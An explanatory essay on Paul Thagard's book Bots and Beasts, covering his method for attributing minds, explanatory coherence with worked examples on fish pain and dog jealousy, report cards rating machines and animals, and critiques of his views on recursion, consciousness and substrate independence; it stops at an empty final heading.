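# Paul Thagard's Bots and Beasts: how it compares machine, animal and human intelligence, and how it was received

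## The book and its procedure for deciding what has a mind

*Bots and Beasts: What Makes Machines, Animals, and People Smart?* is a book by the Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist Paul Thagard that compares the intelligence of machines, animals and people. MIT Press published it on 19 October 2021, thirteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the preface, Thagard asks how computers and animals measure up to human minds and answers that both still fall well short.

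Thagard is an emeritus professor at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. His curriculum vitae (2025) lists a doctorate in philosophy from Toronto, with a thesis on explanation and scientific inference, and a later master's degree in computer science from Michigan. In *AI Boom or Doom?* (2026), he says he has spent more than forty years building computer models that approximate human intelligence. The method of *Bots and Beasts* comes from a theory he developed in those years about how people choose between explanations.

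The first of the book's eight chapters covers the method for attributing minds to machines and animals. Chapter 2 describes human intelligence, which serves as the standard for assessing machines in chapter 3 and animals in chapter 4. Chapter 5 covers the advantages people have over both, and chapter 6 covers when minds began. Chapter 7 discusses the moral treatment of animals and intelligent machines. In chapter 8, on the ethics of artificial intelligence, Thagard recommends policies.

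Thagard lists twelve features of intelligence, which are things that an intelligent being does, such as solving problems, learning and creating. He explains these features using eight mechanisms, which are mental processes such as concepts, analogies and emotions.

### The Attribution Procedure

Some of these items are easy to check, such as whether a chimpanzee can solve a problem, but nobody can directly observe a fish's emotions. Thagard needs a way to decide such cases before he can make comparisons, so on pages 13 and 14 he sets out the Attribution Procedure, an eight-step method for deciding whether an animal or machine has a given mental state, property or process. Closer to Truth's *Thagard’s Neural Representation, Binding, Coherence, Competition*, an article from a broadcaster on science and philosophy, gives the procedure's purpose and its standard, explanatory coherence, but does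 not list the eight steps.

In an interview, Marshall's *Brains to Social Sciences*, Thagard gives four questions for judging any causal hypothesis, which illustrate his style of reasoning. They are not the eight steps, and his examples come from medicine and education, but the questions also apply to "this animal is behaving this way because it is in pain", which is a causal hypothesis. Suppose a dog whimpers and holds up one paw. The first question is what evidence the hypothesis explains, and pain would explain both the whimper and the raised paw. The second is what evidence is hard to explain if the hypothesis is true; perhaps the dog runs normally once its owner leaves the room. The third is what alternative explanations there are, and the dog may have learned that a raised paw brings attention. The fourth is whether an established mechanism connects the cause to the behaviour. In a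 dog one does, since its nerves and brain resemble ours in the relevant ways.

In the same interview, Thagard compares the evidence for consciousness in people, other animals and bacteria. People describe their experiences and behave in ways that consciousness best explains, such as groaning in pain. Birds and other mammals cannot describe their experiences, but they behave similarly and have brain mechanisms like those that support consciousness in humans. Bacteria have neither the behaviour nor any neural processing, and Thagard says there is no evidence that they are conscious.

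### Explanatory coherence

In Thagard's theory, a hypothesis has explanatory coherence to the degree that it fits the evidence and a person's other beliefs. He accepts the hypothesis that fits better than its rivals. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, lists seven principles of the theory. Roughly, a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains and with hypotheses that explain similar things in a similar way. Contradictory propositions do not cohere, and reports of observations have some credibility of their own.

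In one story from the experiments in that review, Cheryl has gained weight, feels tired and suffers from nausea. She may have stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus, or she may be pregnant. By the theory, pregnancy is the better explanation because it accounts for all three symptoms with one assumption. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall used the story to test whether people also prefer simple and general explanations, and according to the review, Thagard's model matches human judgement.

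Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, turned the idea into mathematics. They start with a finite set of elements, which for present purposes are propositions. Some pairs of elements fit together, and each such pair forms a positive constraint. Other pairs resist each other, and each of these forms a negative constraint. Every constraint has a weight, a number for its strength. The task is to divide the elements into an accepted set A and a rejected set R. A division satisfies a positive constraint if both elements land in the same set, and a negative constraint if they land in different sets. The coherence of the division is then

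W = the sum of the weights of all satisfied constraints,

and the most coherent division is the one with the largest W. Thagard and Verbeurgt do not require that a division satisfy every constraint, which may be impossible.

The calculation below compares "fish feel pain" with "fish only react by reflex". It starts from three accepted observations: injured fish breathe faster; they rub the injured spot and learn to avoid what hurt them; and fish lack certain brain regions that process the unpleasantness of pain in humans. The weights are invented for illustration.

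| Constraint | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pain explains the faster breathing | positive | 2 |
| Pain explains the rubbing and avoidance | positive | 4 |
| Reflex explains the faster breathing | positive | 2 |
| Reflex explains the rubbing and avoidance | positive | 1 |
| Reflex fits the missing brain regions | positive | 2 |
| Pain and reflex exclude each other | negative | 8 |

With the observations fixed, four divisions remain:

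- Accept pain and reject reflex: 2 + 4 + 8 = 14.
- Accept reflex and reject pain: 2 + 1 + 2 + 8 = 13.
- Accept both: 2 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 11.
- Reject both: 0.

Pain scores slightly higher than reflex, but if the missing brain regions deserve a weight of 4 instead of 2, reflex rises to 15 and scores higher. The arithmetic therefore does not settle the dispute about fish, but it shows that two people who agree on every observation can reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how much a missing brain region matters.

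The observations have to be fixed because the formula alone gives every division the same W as its reverse. Swapping the accepted and rejected sets leaves every satisfied constraint satisfied. A division that accepts "fish feel pain" and the observations therefore has the same W as one that reverses all those judgements. The principle that gives observations credence of their own breaks the tie.

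Larger problems are also harder to solve because each additional element doubles the number of possible divisions. With 100 propositions, there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so under the usual assumption in computer science, no efficient method solves every case exactly. They therefore use approximations, including an artificial neural network in which coherent propositions excite each other and incoherent ones inhibit each other.

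Thagard prefers coherence to its main competitor, Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. He told Marshall that the necessary probabilities are rarely available in real life and that the calculations are too hard for human minds. Exact coherence is also too hard to calculate, and only the approximations avoid this problem. The lack of numbers seems to be just as much a problem for coherence, since nobody has measured how strongly a missing brain region counts against fish pain, whether as a probability or as a weight. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) describes models of this family as giving each constraint a fixed weight, and proposes instead that a violated constraint should gain strength until it holds. *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* finds conceptual confusions in the assumption that people reason by computing a function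 like Thagard's. That objection is less damaging to the Attribution Procedure, which could be a good way to judge minds even if nobody's brain works like that.

### Fish pain and dog jealousy

Thagard calls fish a "trickier case" because their brains are so limited compared with those of birds and mammals, but he thinks some behavioural evidence suggests that they feel pain.

The behaviour in the worked example is real. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, cites a 2019 study in which fish in pain breathed faster, avoided the source and rubbed the places that hurt. Other findings are hard to explain as a simple reflex. Fish that have learned to avoid a place where they were shocked will return there to feed after long enough without food, so they seem to weigh one need against another.

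The anatomical evidence is harder to interpret. Brian Key's article "Why fish do not feel pain" appeared in the journal *Animal Sentience* (2016) and drew many replies, including one by Donald Broom, who argued that fish brains and behaviour both indicate a capacity for pain. A team that included philosophers and scientists from several countries later took a middle position, which the University of Texas at Arlington's *Do fish feel pain?* (2021) summarises. The team accepted that fish lack certain brain regions that process the unpleasantness of pain in humans, but did not consider this definitive proof that fish feel no pain. Another part of the fish brain might serve the same function. The missing regions are therefore some evidence against fish pain but far from decisive, which is roughly what Thagard's hedged answer depends on.

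Thagard is more confident about dogs, and told Marshall that several experimental results imply they get jealous. He did not name the experiments there, but three published before his book make a good case study, because the third ruled out a simpler explanation that the first two had not.

Christine Harris, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, had owners pay attention to three objects, one of them a stuffed dog, in front of their dogs. Faunalytics' *Jealousy in Dogs* reports that the dogs were more aggressive towards the stuffed dog than towards the other objects and tried harder to win back their owners' attention. The result bears on an older dispute, described in UC San Diego's *Dog Jealousy*, over whether jealousy requires complex thought; some scientists regard it as a social construct. The aggression may also have a simpler explanation, such as a dog's usual reaction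 to a strange dog.

Cook, Prichard and colleagues (2018), in *Jealousy in dogs?*, measured activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in aggression, while dogs watched a caregiver give food to a fake dog. They found more activity in the dogs that scored higher for aggressiveness. Critics objected that this was only a correlation and that aggressive dogs might react the same way to any unfamiliar dog, whether or not it was given food. The objection seems right, because a brain scan that shows aggression does not distinguish jealous aggression from other kinds.

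The best-controlled of these experiments is in *Dogs Mentally Represent Jealousy-Inducing Social Interactions* (2021), by Amalia Bastos and her colleagues. Eighteen dogs could tell that their owner was interacting with either a fake dog or a fleece-covered cylinder behind a barrier, but could not see it happen. The dogs pulled on their leads much harder when the hidden object was the fake dog. The fake dog's presence did not produce this reaction unless the owner was interacting with it. Bastos told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Dogs Act Jealously Even When They Don’t See Their Rival*, that earlier studies had confounded jealousy with play, interest or aggression. She claims that dogs display jealous behaviour and can represent the situation that provokes it. Thagard's claim that dogs *get* jealous also attributes a feeling to them, and to support that he needs the similarity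 between dog and human brains as well as the experiments.

### Behaviour, analogy and rival explanations

Attributing minds by behaviour alone would be simpler but less reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* points out that very different processes can cause similar behaviour. A toy robotic dog, for example, can whimper. Under Thagard's method, the whimper is weak evidence of pain because it has a better explanation. Somebody built the toy to make that noise, and the toy contains nothing that resembles a mechanism for pain.

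Another traditional method is analogy. I know that I have a mind and this creature resembles me, so it probably has one too. The argument becomes weaker as the creature becomes less like a person, and it gives no guidance about which resemblances matter. Thagard's method is instead a form of inference to the best explanation. LSE's *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (2024), a dialogue between a supporter of animal consciousness research and his inner critic, opens with the supporter defending this kind of inference. He argues that we attribute minds even to other people because minds best explain what they do, and that all sciences reason this way. On this view, we can attribute a mind to a fish, even though it lacks a human brain, if a mind explains its behavior better than anything else does.

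The difficult part is ruling out other explanations, since the verdict can only be as good as the list of alternatives. Reflex is a weak alternative to pain because fish behaviour is often more flexible than a reflex. A commenter on the online essay *Fish feel pain* offers a stronger one, suggesting that evolution might well give moderately complicated animals most of the behaviour we associate with pain, including responses to painkillers. It is an open question whether conscious experience is the best, the only or the easiest way to produce that behaviour.

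If a flexible but unconscious damage signal replaces reflex in the worked example, it explains the breathing (2) and the rubbing and avoidance (4) as well as pain does, and it fits the missing brain regions (2) as well as reflex did. With the same conflict weight of 8, it scores 16 against 14 for pain, so pain no longer leads, even though the evidence about the fish is the same. Thagard could reply that pain has extra support, because the same behaviour in humans does come from felt pain and his theory counts analogous explanations as coherent. If that link has a weight of 3, pain leads again, 17 to 16. But the result then depends on an analogy with humans, and the two sides dispute whether that analogy holds for an animal with such a different brain. One of the replies to Key, by Victoria Braithwaite and Paula Droege, is titled "Why human pain can't tell us whether fish feel pain".

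Entering all three hypotheses together does not help. Three mutually exclusive hypotheses produce three conflicts, of which at most two can be satisfied. Accepting two hypotheses satisfies as many conflicts as accepting one, and it adds the second hypothesis's explanatory links to the total. With the original weights, before the added analogy, accepting both pain and the unconscious signal gives 30, while accepting the signal alone gives 24, even though the two cannot both be the whole cause. Raising all three conflict weights equally does not change this ranking. Anyone using the formula this way must compare the hypotheses in pairs or add a rule that only one can be accepted.

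In a philosophical study of fish sentience, Duran-Le Peuch argues that the scientific evidence underdetermines sentience, meaning that it is compatible with an animal being sentient or not, and that neither analogy nor inference to the best explanation avoids this problem. This doesn't seem to me a good enough reason to withhold any verdict on fish, because one hypothesis can still explain the evidence better than another when both are compatible with it, and scientists regularly choose between such hypotheses.

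## The twenty-item checklist and the ratings of machines and animals

Thagard uses the Attribution Procedure to decide one question at a time, such as whether a fish feels pain. To compare whole minds, he takes his questions from a checklist of twenty items, which Closer to Truth gives in full. The twelve features of intelligence are problem solving, learning, understanding, reasoning, perceiving, planning, deciding, abstracting, creating, feeling, acting and communicating. The eight mechanisms are images, concepts, rules, analogies, emotions, language, intentional action and consciousness. Thagard rates each machine or animal on these items and calls its set of ratings a report card.

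### Where the items come from

Thagard does not begin by defining intelligence. He told Marshall that most concepts have no strict definition and that we recognise them by typical features. In *AI Boom or Doom?*, Thagard describes a concept as a combination of standard examples, typical features and contributions to explanation. For intelligence, the examples are people such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Ludwig van Beethoven, and the twelve features are things such people do.

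Darwin's work illustrates much of the list. He had to solve the problem of how new species arise. He learned from pigeon breeders, perceived small differences between specimens, reasoned from them to common ancestry and created a theory that he communicated in a book. Several of the mechanisms help explain how he did it. He drew an analogy between breeders choosing which birds to mate and the environment determining which animals survive. He also formed a new concept, natural selection, and sketched an image of a branching tree.

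Among the mechanisms, rules are if-then connections, such as "if the light is red, stop". Intentional action comes from an intention, unlike a reflex. Thagard told Marshall that an emotion is a pattern of brain activity that combines the situation, an evaluation of it against the organism's goals, and signals from the body such as heart rate. According to Thagard, a common set of neural mechanisms can carry out all eight, and researchers have modelled many of those on computers. If he is right, none of the eight is by definition impossible for a machine.

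Because the features are typical and not compulsory, a being can lack one, as a chimpanzee lacks language, and still be intelligent. This is one advantage of the checklist over IQ, which Thagard thinks captures only a narrow linguistic and mathematical part of intelligence. In *Policy Recommendations*, an extract from the last chapter of *Bots and Beasts*, he extends this criticism to *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. He argues that a fixation on IQ and *g* has drawn attention away from nonverbal abilities such as emotions and spatial navigation. He also thinks that the search for correlations between test scores has discouraged psychologists from looking for the mechanisms behind them, and that the focus on IQ has sometimes helped people who wanted to argue against racial equality.

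Beethoven is a good example of what an IQ score leaves out, since little of what makes a symphony intelligent is verbal or mathematical. Spatial navigation is another example, but it fits Thagard's checklist less well because it is not one of the twenty items. A bee that finds its way home over several kilometres can only be credited under perceiving, planning or problem solving.

### How Thagard rates machines and animals

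According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, the machines on Thagard's list include Watson, AlphaZero, virtual assistants and self-driving cars. Watson is the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The animals include bees, octopuses, dogs, dolphins and chimpanzees.

Thagard assigns the ratings himself, based on other people's research. His *Bibliography in APA format* includes a 2015 brain-imaging study of how dogs respond to the smells of familiar and unfamiliar people and dogs. The study is directly relevant to perceiving, but it is relevant to feeling only if a dog's brain response to a familiar smell is good evidence that the dog feels something. Thagard devised the Attribution Procedure for this kind of inference.

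Thagard told Marshall that animals and computers have most of the features and mechanisms but are "not nearly as intelligent as humans". Both statements can be true only if the ratings come in degrees and having an item to a small degree counts for much less than having it fully.

In *AI Boom or Doom?*, Thagard recalls giving low ratings to all the leading AI models on benchmarks that included all eight mechanisms, an evaluation he now calls obsolete. Watson and AlphaZero both rated poorly, although Watson could win a quiz and AlphaZero could beat any human at chess. In the preface to *Bots and Beasts*, Thagard names consciousness, emotion and creativity as the human capacities that AI still lacked in 2021.

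The animals did better on some of these items. Thagard holds that many kinds of animals are conscious and can experience some degree of pain, suffering and emotion, and that the great apes come close to humans in many respects. He credits octopuses with opening jars to reach food and dogs with jealousy. His view that mammals are conscious also applies to dolphins. He credits bees with less, and would argue that making honey does not cause them to suffer. He wants to avoid both the "romantic" view that animals are the moral equals of people and "killjoy" doubts about their abilities, but he concludes that all of them fall well short of humans.

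### A driverless car and a chimpanzee

The table applies the twelve features to a driverless car and a chimpanzee. The entries in italics are verdicts by Thagard or his publisher, some of them about AI or animals in general. The other entries only describe the sort of evidence a grader would start from.

| Feature | Driverless car | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | *Yes: navigates cities* | *Yes: solves social problems and gathers food with tools* |
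| Learning | *Yes: improves with experience* | *Yes, like many animals* |
| Understanding | Little outside driving | May use a tool well without knowing why it works |
| Reasoning | Predicts what other road users will do | Can infer from clues where food is |
| Perceiving | Detects roads, vehicles and people | Sees and hears much as people do |
| Planning | Works out a route | *Yes: can plan for the future* |
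| Deciding | Chooses when to brake or give way | Chooses between foods, tools and allies |
| Abstracting | Sorts objects into categories such as "cyclist" | Can compare small quantities |
| Creating | *Falls short* | Makes simple tools from sticks |
| Feeling | *Falls short* | *Yes, to a degree* |
| Acting | Steers and brakes | Moves about and handles objects |
| Communicating | Signals to other drivers | Calls and gestures |

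The car arguably has ten of the twelve features, which fits Thagard's remark that computers have most of them. But the case for crediting it with them is weak, because it shows nearly all of them only in driving.

Thagard's low ratings for leading AI apply to the car on every mechanism: images, concepts, rules, analogies, emotions, language, intentional action and consciousness. His account of concepts suggests why a low rating need not mean zero. The car's category "cyclist" rests on many examples and picks out typical features, such as two wheels and a rider, but the car does not use the category to explain anything, such as why cyclists swerve around potholes. On Thagard's account, the car has only part of a concept.

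The chimpanzee does much better on emotions and consciousness, since Thagard thinks mammals have both. It does badly on language. Thagard told Marshall that language depends on recursion, the ability to embed thoughts within thoughts, and that the brain mechanisms for recursion evolved only in roughly the last 100,000 years, long after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The chimpanzee does seem to act intentionally, at least when it carries a tool to the place where it will need it.

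Images, concepts, rules and analogies are harder to grade. Suppose a chimpanzee meets an unfamiliar kind of nut and cracks it with a stone. It may have pictured the result, recognised the object as a nut, followed a rule such as "if it is hard, hit it", or noticed a similarity to a nut it cracked last week. Any of these four mechanisms would explain the behaviour, so a generous grader could credit the chimpanzee with all four and a strict grader with only one. It would take further experiments to show which grader was right.

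### Overlapping items and one judge

Some items on the list of features resemble items on the list of mechanisms. Feeling resembles emotions, communicating resembles language, and acting resembles intentional action. Thagard can defend the overlap, since the mechanisms are supposed to explain the features, and an animal or machine can sometimes have the feature without the similar mechanism. Bees communicate the location of food by dancing, though they lack language, and a car acts, though it is doubtful that it intends anything.

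The overlap still matters to anyone who adds up the ratings, because counting feeling and emotions as two items rather than one can change which total is higher. Suppose each item is worth up to one point, and a machine scores 10 and an animal 8.5 on the other eighteen items. If the animal gets full marks for both feeling and emotions and the machine gets none, the animal wins 10.5 to 10. If the two count as a single item, the machine wins 10 to 9.5.

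Another difficulty is that the eight mechanisms come from an account of how people think. AlphaZero beats every human chess player without emotions or, as far as anyone knows, analogies. A low rating on those items shows that it works differently from a person, not that it is less intelligent. Thagard told Marshall that consciousness only "sometimes" contributes to intelligence, yet an unconscious machine loses marks for it on every report card. In *AI Boom or Doom?*, he goes further and says that a lack of emotions and consciousness does not stop an AI model from understanding things.

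Thagard is also the only judge, and another judge might weigh the same evidence differently, as in the dispute over fish pain. Several experts could be given the same evidence and fill in the report cards separately, so that their ratings could be compared. Without a check like this, readers can examine Thagard's reasons for each rating, but they cannot tell how much the result depends on who did the rating.

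### Tests that measure the wrong thing

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses problems that affect any such comparison, though not *Bots and Beasts* itself, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 lecture. One of her topics is construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test accurately measures the general ability it is supposed to measure. A test that works well for people may fail for a machine, which can reach the right answers by memory or by shortcuts that people would not use.

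Her example from the study of animals is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was using tiny changes in the questioner's expression to judge when to stop tapping. A report card written in 1904 would have rated him highly for reasoning, but his remarkable ability was perception.

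Better experiments do not always settle the matter quickly. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third puppet push it back down. Most infants then reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred helpful behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they varied the bouncing, the infants' choices changed with it. The original study's first author replied in 2015 with new experiments, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. A grader following this evidence would have had to revise the infants' rating at least once, and many items on an animal's report card are based on far less research.

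Some of Mitchell's evidence supports Thagard's decision to look at mechanisms as well as performance. Her group gave people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, visual puzzles in which they had to find the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. When the models got the answer right, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Otherwise, the models gave a wrong rule, or one that fitted the examples but wasn't the one intended. Newer models have since overtaken o3, but a checklist of features alone would still count all the correct answers equally, while a grader who also asks about concepts and rules has a reason to tell them apart.

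### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to ranking all minds on a single scale. They criticize a common picture of AI progress, not Thagard's book. They use "strange intelligence" to mean a pattern of abilities unlike the human one. A system with this pattern is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and may combine brilliant insights with mistakes that few humans would make.

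Chilson and Schwitzgebel understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Reducing that to one number would require listing the kinds of tasks, deciding how much each matters, and combining the scores. They argue that any such formula would be arbitrary, because another formula, about equally plausible, would give a very different result. IQ does not solve the problem either. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but they deny that this shows human-level general intelligence.

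Thagard agrees with them about IQ, and a report card with twenty ratings is much better than a single score. But his conclusion that animals and machines fall far short of people is a ranking, which again raises the question of how much each item matters.

His best reply is that the ranking may not depend on how the items are weighted. If people rate higher than driverless cars on all twenty items, people come out ahead whatever the weights. If people rated lower on one item and the gaps were all the same size, that item would have to count for more than the other nineteen together to reverse the result, which is unlikely.

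The reply works only if each item covers a wide range of tasks. AlphaZero would get top marks for its chess if problem solving meant the hardest problem a system can solve, but it does badly if problem solving means the variety of problems a system can solve. Thagard needs the second reading, which is reasonable for the machines of 2021. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs and driverless cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

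Animals are a little harder to rank below people, because people do not clearly outperform them at perceiving. Dogs have a much better sense of smell than people, and dolphins find objects by echolocation. One or two such exceptions would not overturn Thagard's ranking, but a different list might. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes should not be the standard for general intelligence, and point out that people cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. If the checklist included enough items like these, people would no longer lead on nearly all of it.

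Thagard can answer that he wanted to compare animals and machines with human minds, so a list based on human abilities is the right one. This seems fair, but it limits what the ratings can establish. A low rating for an octopus shows that its mind is not much like Darwin's, but the octopus may still be very good at solving the problems it faces.

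## The book's conclusions about human advantages, consciousness and ethics

Thagard rates people above the machines and animals he examined, and chapter 5 of *Bots and Beasts* is about what gives them that lead. One advantage he names in his preface is the ability to learn how to learn. A student who notices that she remembers more from testing herself than from rereading her notes can change how she studies every subject. AlphaZero also improved with practice, but its engineers chose how it practiced, and the program could not switch to a better method. The difference between people and animals is less sharp. Monkeys that have worked through hundreds of similar puzzles learn new ones of the same type much faster, so they have also learned something about how to learn, though the benefit seems limited to that type.

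People also learn from far fewer examples than the machines of the time did. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), a paper he finished before the book came out, Thagard notes that DeepMind's Go program improved by playing itself millions of times, which used a lot of electricity. He thought that deep learning, the technique behind such programs, needed so many examples because it had no understanding of causes. A child who burns her hand on a stove learns from that one burn that heat hurt her, so she is careful around hot pans as well.

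### Recursion and differences in kind

A third advantage is recursive thinking, in which one thought contains another. "Anna suspects that Ben knows she lied" describes Anna's thought about Ben's thought. Thagard also attributes to recursion the human ability to make tools for making other tools. A chimpanzee can strip a twig to fish for termites, but a person can make a blade and then use it to carve a spear.

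Thagard's account of how people acquired recursion starts with food. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses around 20% of its energy, so a larger brain would normally have required more foraging. Cooking made food easier to digest, and Thagard follows researchers who think this allowed the brain to grow dramatically in *Homo erectus*, about 1.5 million years ago. Recursion came more than a million years later, once the brain had enough interacting neurons to represent its own representations. Cooking may therefore have been necessary for recursion, but it was clearly not enough.

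Charles Darwin thought that the minds of people and animals differ only in degree, and that the Golden Rule and other ethical principles grew out of how animals already think. Thagard (2022), in *Darwin and the golden rule*, calls both claims false. His test for a difference in kind is whether a mechanism has emergent properties, which are roughly properties that a whole has because its parts interact and that no part has alone. These properties can appear at a tipping point. Water cools gradually but freezes at a particular temperature, and brains could likewise have grown gradually until recursion became possible.

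The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. To follow it, Anna has to imagine being Ben and judging what Anna does. This is recursion, because it puts one point of view inside another. A chimpanzee may comfort an injured companion without any such thought, because the companion's distress upsets it. Thagard argues that Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow, also requires recursion. He concludes that only humans can think about ethics in this way.

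Others before Thagard thought that Darwin had overstated the continuity between human and animal minds. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued that people are far better than animals at reasoning about higher-order relations, such as seeing that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account. They thought language or culture alone could not explain so large a gap.

However, a difference in kind does not by itself make people superior. Some fish sense electric fields with organs that people lack, so by Thagard's test they presumably differ in kind from us too. To argue that recursion makes people superior, he also has to show how much it makes possible, and language, art and ethics make a strong case.

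Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They ask what made symphonies and scientific theories possible, and name four ingredients besides language: invention, complex inference, self-awareness and embodiment (having a body that acts in the world). They think many animals have all four, so they call it "untenable" that human intelligence, apart from complex language, differs qualitatively from theirs. Chimpanzees, for example, improve a termite-fishing tool in several steps, sometimes before they first use it, which suggests that they know what shape they want. Pothos and Widdows attribute much of the remaining gap to the knowledge human communities share, above all in writing.

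Pothos and Widdows concede a lot to Thagard by making an exception for language, since he thinks language depends on recursion. They cite brain-imaging studies that separate language from abstract reasoning, but this does not refute Thagard, who locates recursion in thought as well as speech. Their case for self-awareness is also weak. They say science requires awareness of the limits of one's own understanding, but their examples of animal intelligence mostly concern tools, puzzles and social skills. The magpies in Thagard's preface recognise themselves in mirrors, but even this shows only that they know their own bodies. Pothos and Widdows make a stronger argument about writing. People had recursive minds for tens of thousands of years before they had writing or modern science, so recursion alone cannot explain those achievements.

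### When consciousness began

In his preface, Thagard says that consciousness began much earlier in evolution, but only when animals such as fish developed brains large enough to combine thoughts.

Combining is central to the theory of consciousness that Thagard developed with the cognitive scientist Terrence Stewart. In the version that Closer to Truth summarises, groups of neurons represent things by their patterns of firing, and the brain binds several patterns into a more complex representation. These complex representations compete, and the winner contributes to conscious experience. Thagard later added coherence as a separate mechanism. Pain may combine a signal of injury, changes in the body, an emotional response and a judgement about the situation. An injury signal alone would not be enough to produce the experience of pain.

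The hungry fish that return to feed where they were shocked fit this theory fairly well, because a representation of food seems to have outcompeted a representation of danger. But two unconscious drives could compete in the same way, so the behaviour does not show that the fish bind anything into an experience. It is also unclear how large a brain consciousness requires. A honeybee has only about a million neurons, yet it can connect a colour and a smell with a place where it found nectar. If that counts as combining thoughts, consciousness may have begun in animals with much smaller brains than fish have.

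Bacteria are an easier case for Thagard because they have no neurons, and so no patterns of firing that could be bound together or compete. The psychologist Arthur Reber disagrees. His paper *Caterpillars, consciousness and the origins of mind* (2016) proposed that consciousness has a cellular basis, and Closer to Truth's *Reber’s Cellular Basis of Consciousness* quotes his view that "sentience emerged with life itself". He thinks even the most primitive bacteria have tiny minds, because they sense their surroundings and respond to them.

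A 2019 post, excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Arguing for and against consciousness in single-celled organisms*, replies that self-driving cars sense, react, move and communicate in much more complex ways than bacteria do. Anyone who attributes consciousness to bacteria because of such behaviour should therefore attribute it to the cars first. Reber can avoid this conclusion because he thinks that minds require living cells and that AI cannot be conscious. But then the behaviour of bacteria is not enough to show that they are conscious, and he needs another reason to think that a cell is sufficient for consciousness. The post also makes a weaker claim about fish than *Bots and Beasts* does, saying that their pain-related behaviour does not clearly require conscious experience to explain it.

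### The energy argument

Thagard's theory ties consciousness to mechanisms in brains, which raises the question of whether a computer could have a mind at all. According to substrate independence, a mind does not depend on the material that it runs on, so the right program could think in silicon as well as in neurons. Thagard argues against this as follows:

1. In any real system, processing information depends on having energy.
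2. The energy that a system can use depends on what the system is made of.
3. So processing information depends on what the system is made of.
4. So substrate independence is false.

He admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because A can depend on B and B on C without A depending on C. He supports it with evidence about particular systems. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial neural network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, about 25 million times as much. Chips that imitate neurons use far less energy than conventional ones, so energy use depends on the hardware even among computers.

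He also answers the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with circuits that behave identically. The person would act the same throughout, which suggests that the material makes no difference. Thagard objects that Chalmers assumes the replacement would work. Silicon chips are much larger than the groups of neurons they would replace, run on a different timescale and need electricity instead of glucose. He adds that after decades of work on artificial hearts, surgeons still use them only as temporary replacements.

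The most serious objection is that all this concerns how much energy a mind needs to run, not whether it would exist. If a program drains one laptop's battery twice as fast as another's, both laptops are still running the same program. Thagard says that A depends on B when changes in B cause important changes in A. Believers in substrate independence can accept that a change of material alters speed and energy use, but they deny that it has to alter what the system thinks or feels, and the energy figures do not show that it does. Thagard replies that speed matters because an animal that recognises predators too slowly will die, but this shows only that a slow mind would not survive in the wild.

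Poczobut's *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* ("Is consciousness independent of its substrate?") opens with opposing quotations from Chalmers and Thagard. Chalmers says that what counts is the brain's abstract causal organisation, which many materials could have. Thagard says that simulated thinking may not be conscious, "just as simulations of ocean waves are not wet". With this comparison, Thagard assumes what he needs to prove. A simulated calculator really does calculate, and the dispute is over whether consciousness is more like calculation or wetness.

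Thagard thinks that birds, mammals and fish are all conscious, so he must accept that somewhat different brains can produce consciousness. Yet he largely agrees with the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, who doubt that very different brains produce the same mental states as often as people suppose. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* defends a limited version of the idea against them, with the brains of birds and mammals as one of the disputed cases. Polger and Shapiro count a case only if the mental state is the same and the brains differ more than trivially, but the article points out that both conditions leave room for judgement. Thagard can say that all these animals use neurons fuelled by glucose, but the energy argument does not explain why silicon would be too different.

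Thagard's stated conclusion is more modest than step 4 suggests. He says that substrate independence fails in important real cases, not in every case, and that only further research can show whether computers could reproduce human thought. This casts doubt on plans to achieve immortality by uploading minds to computers, because the upload might not be conscious. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a later paper, reaches a similar conclusion, that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like brains or living things.

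### Vital needs

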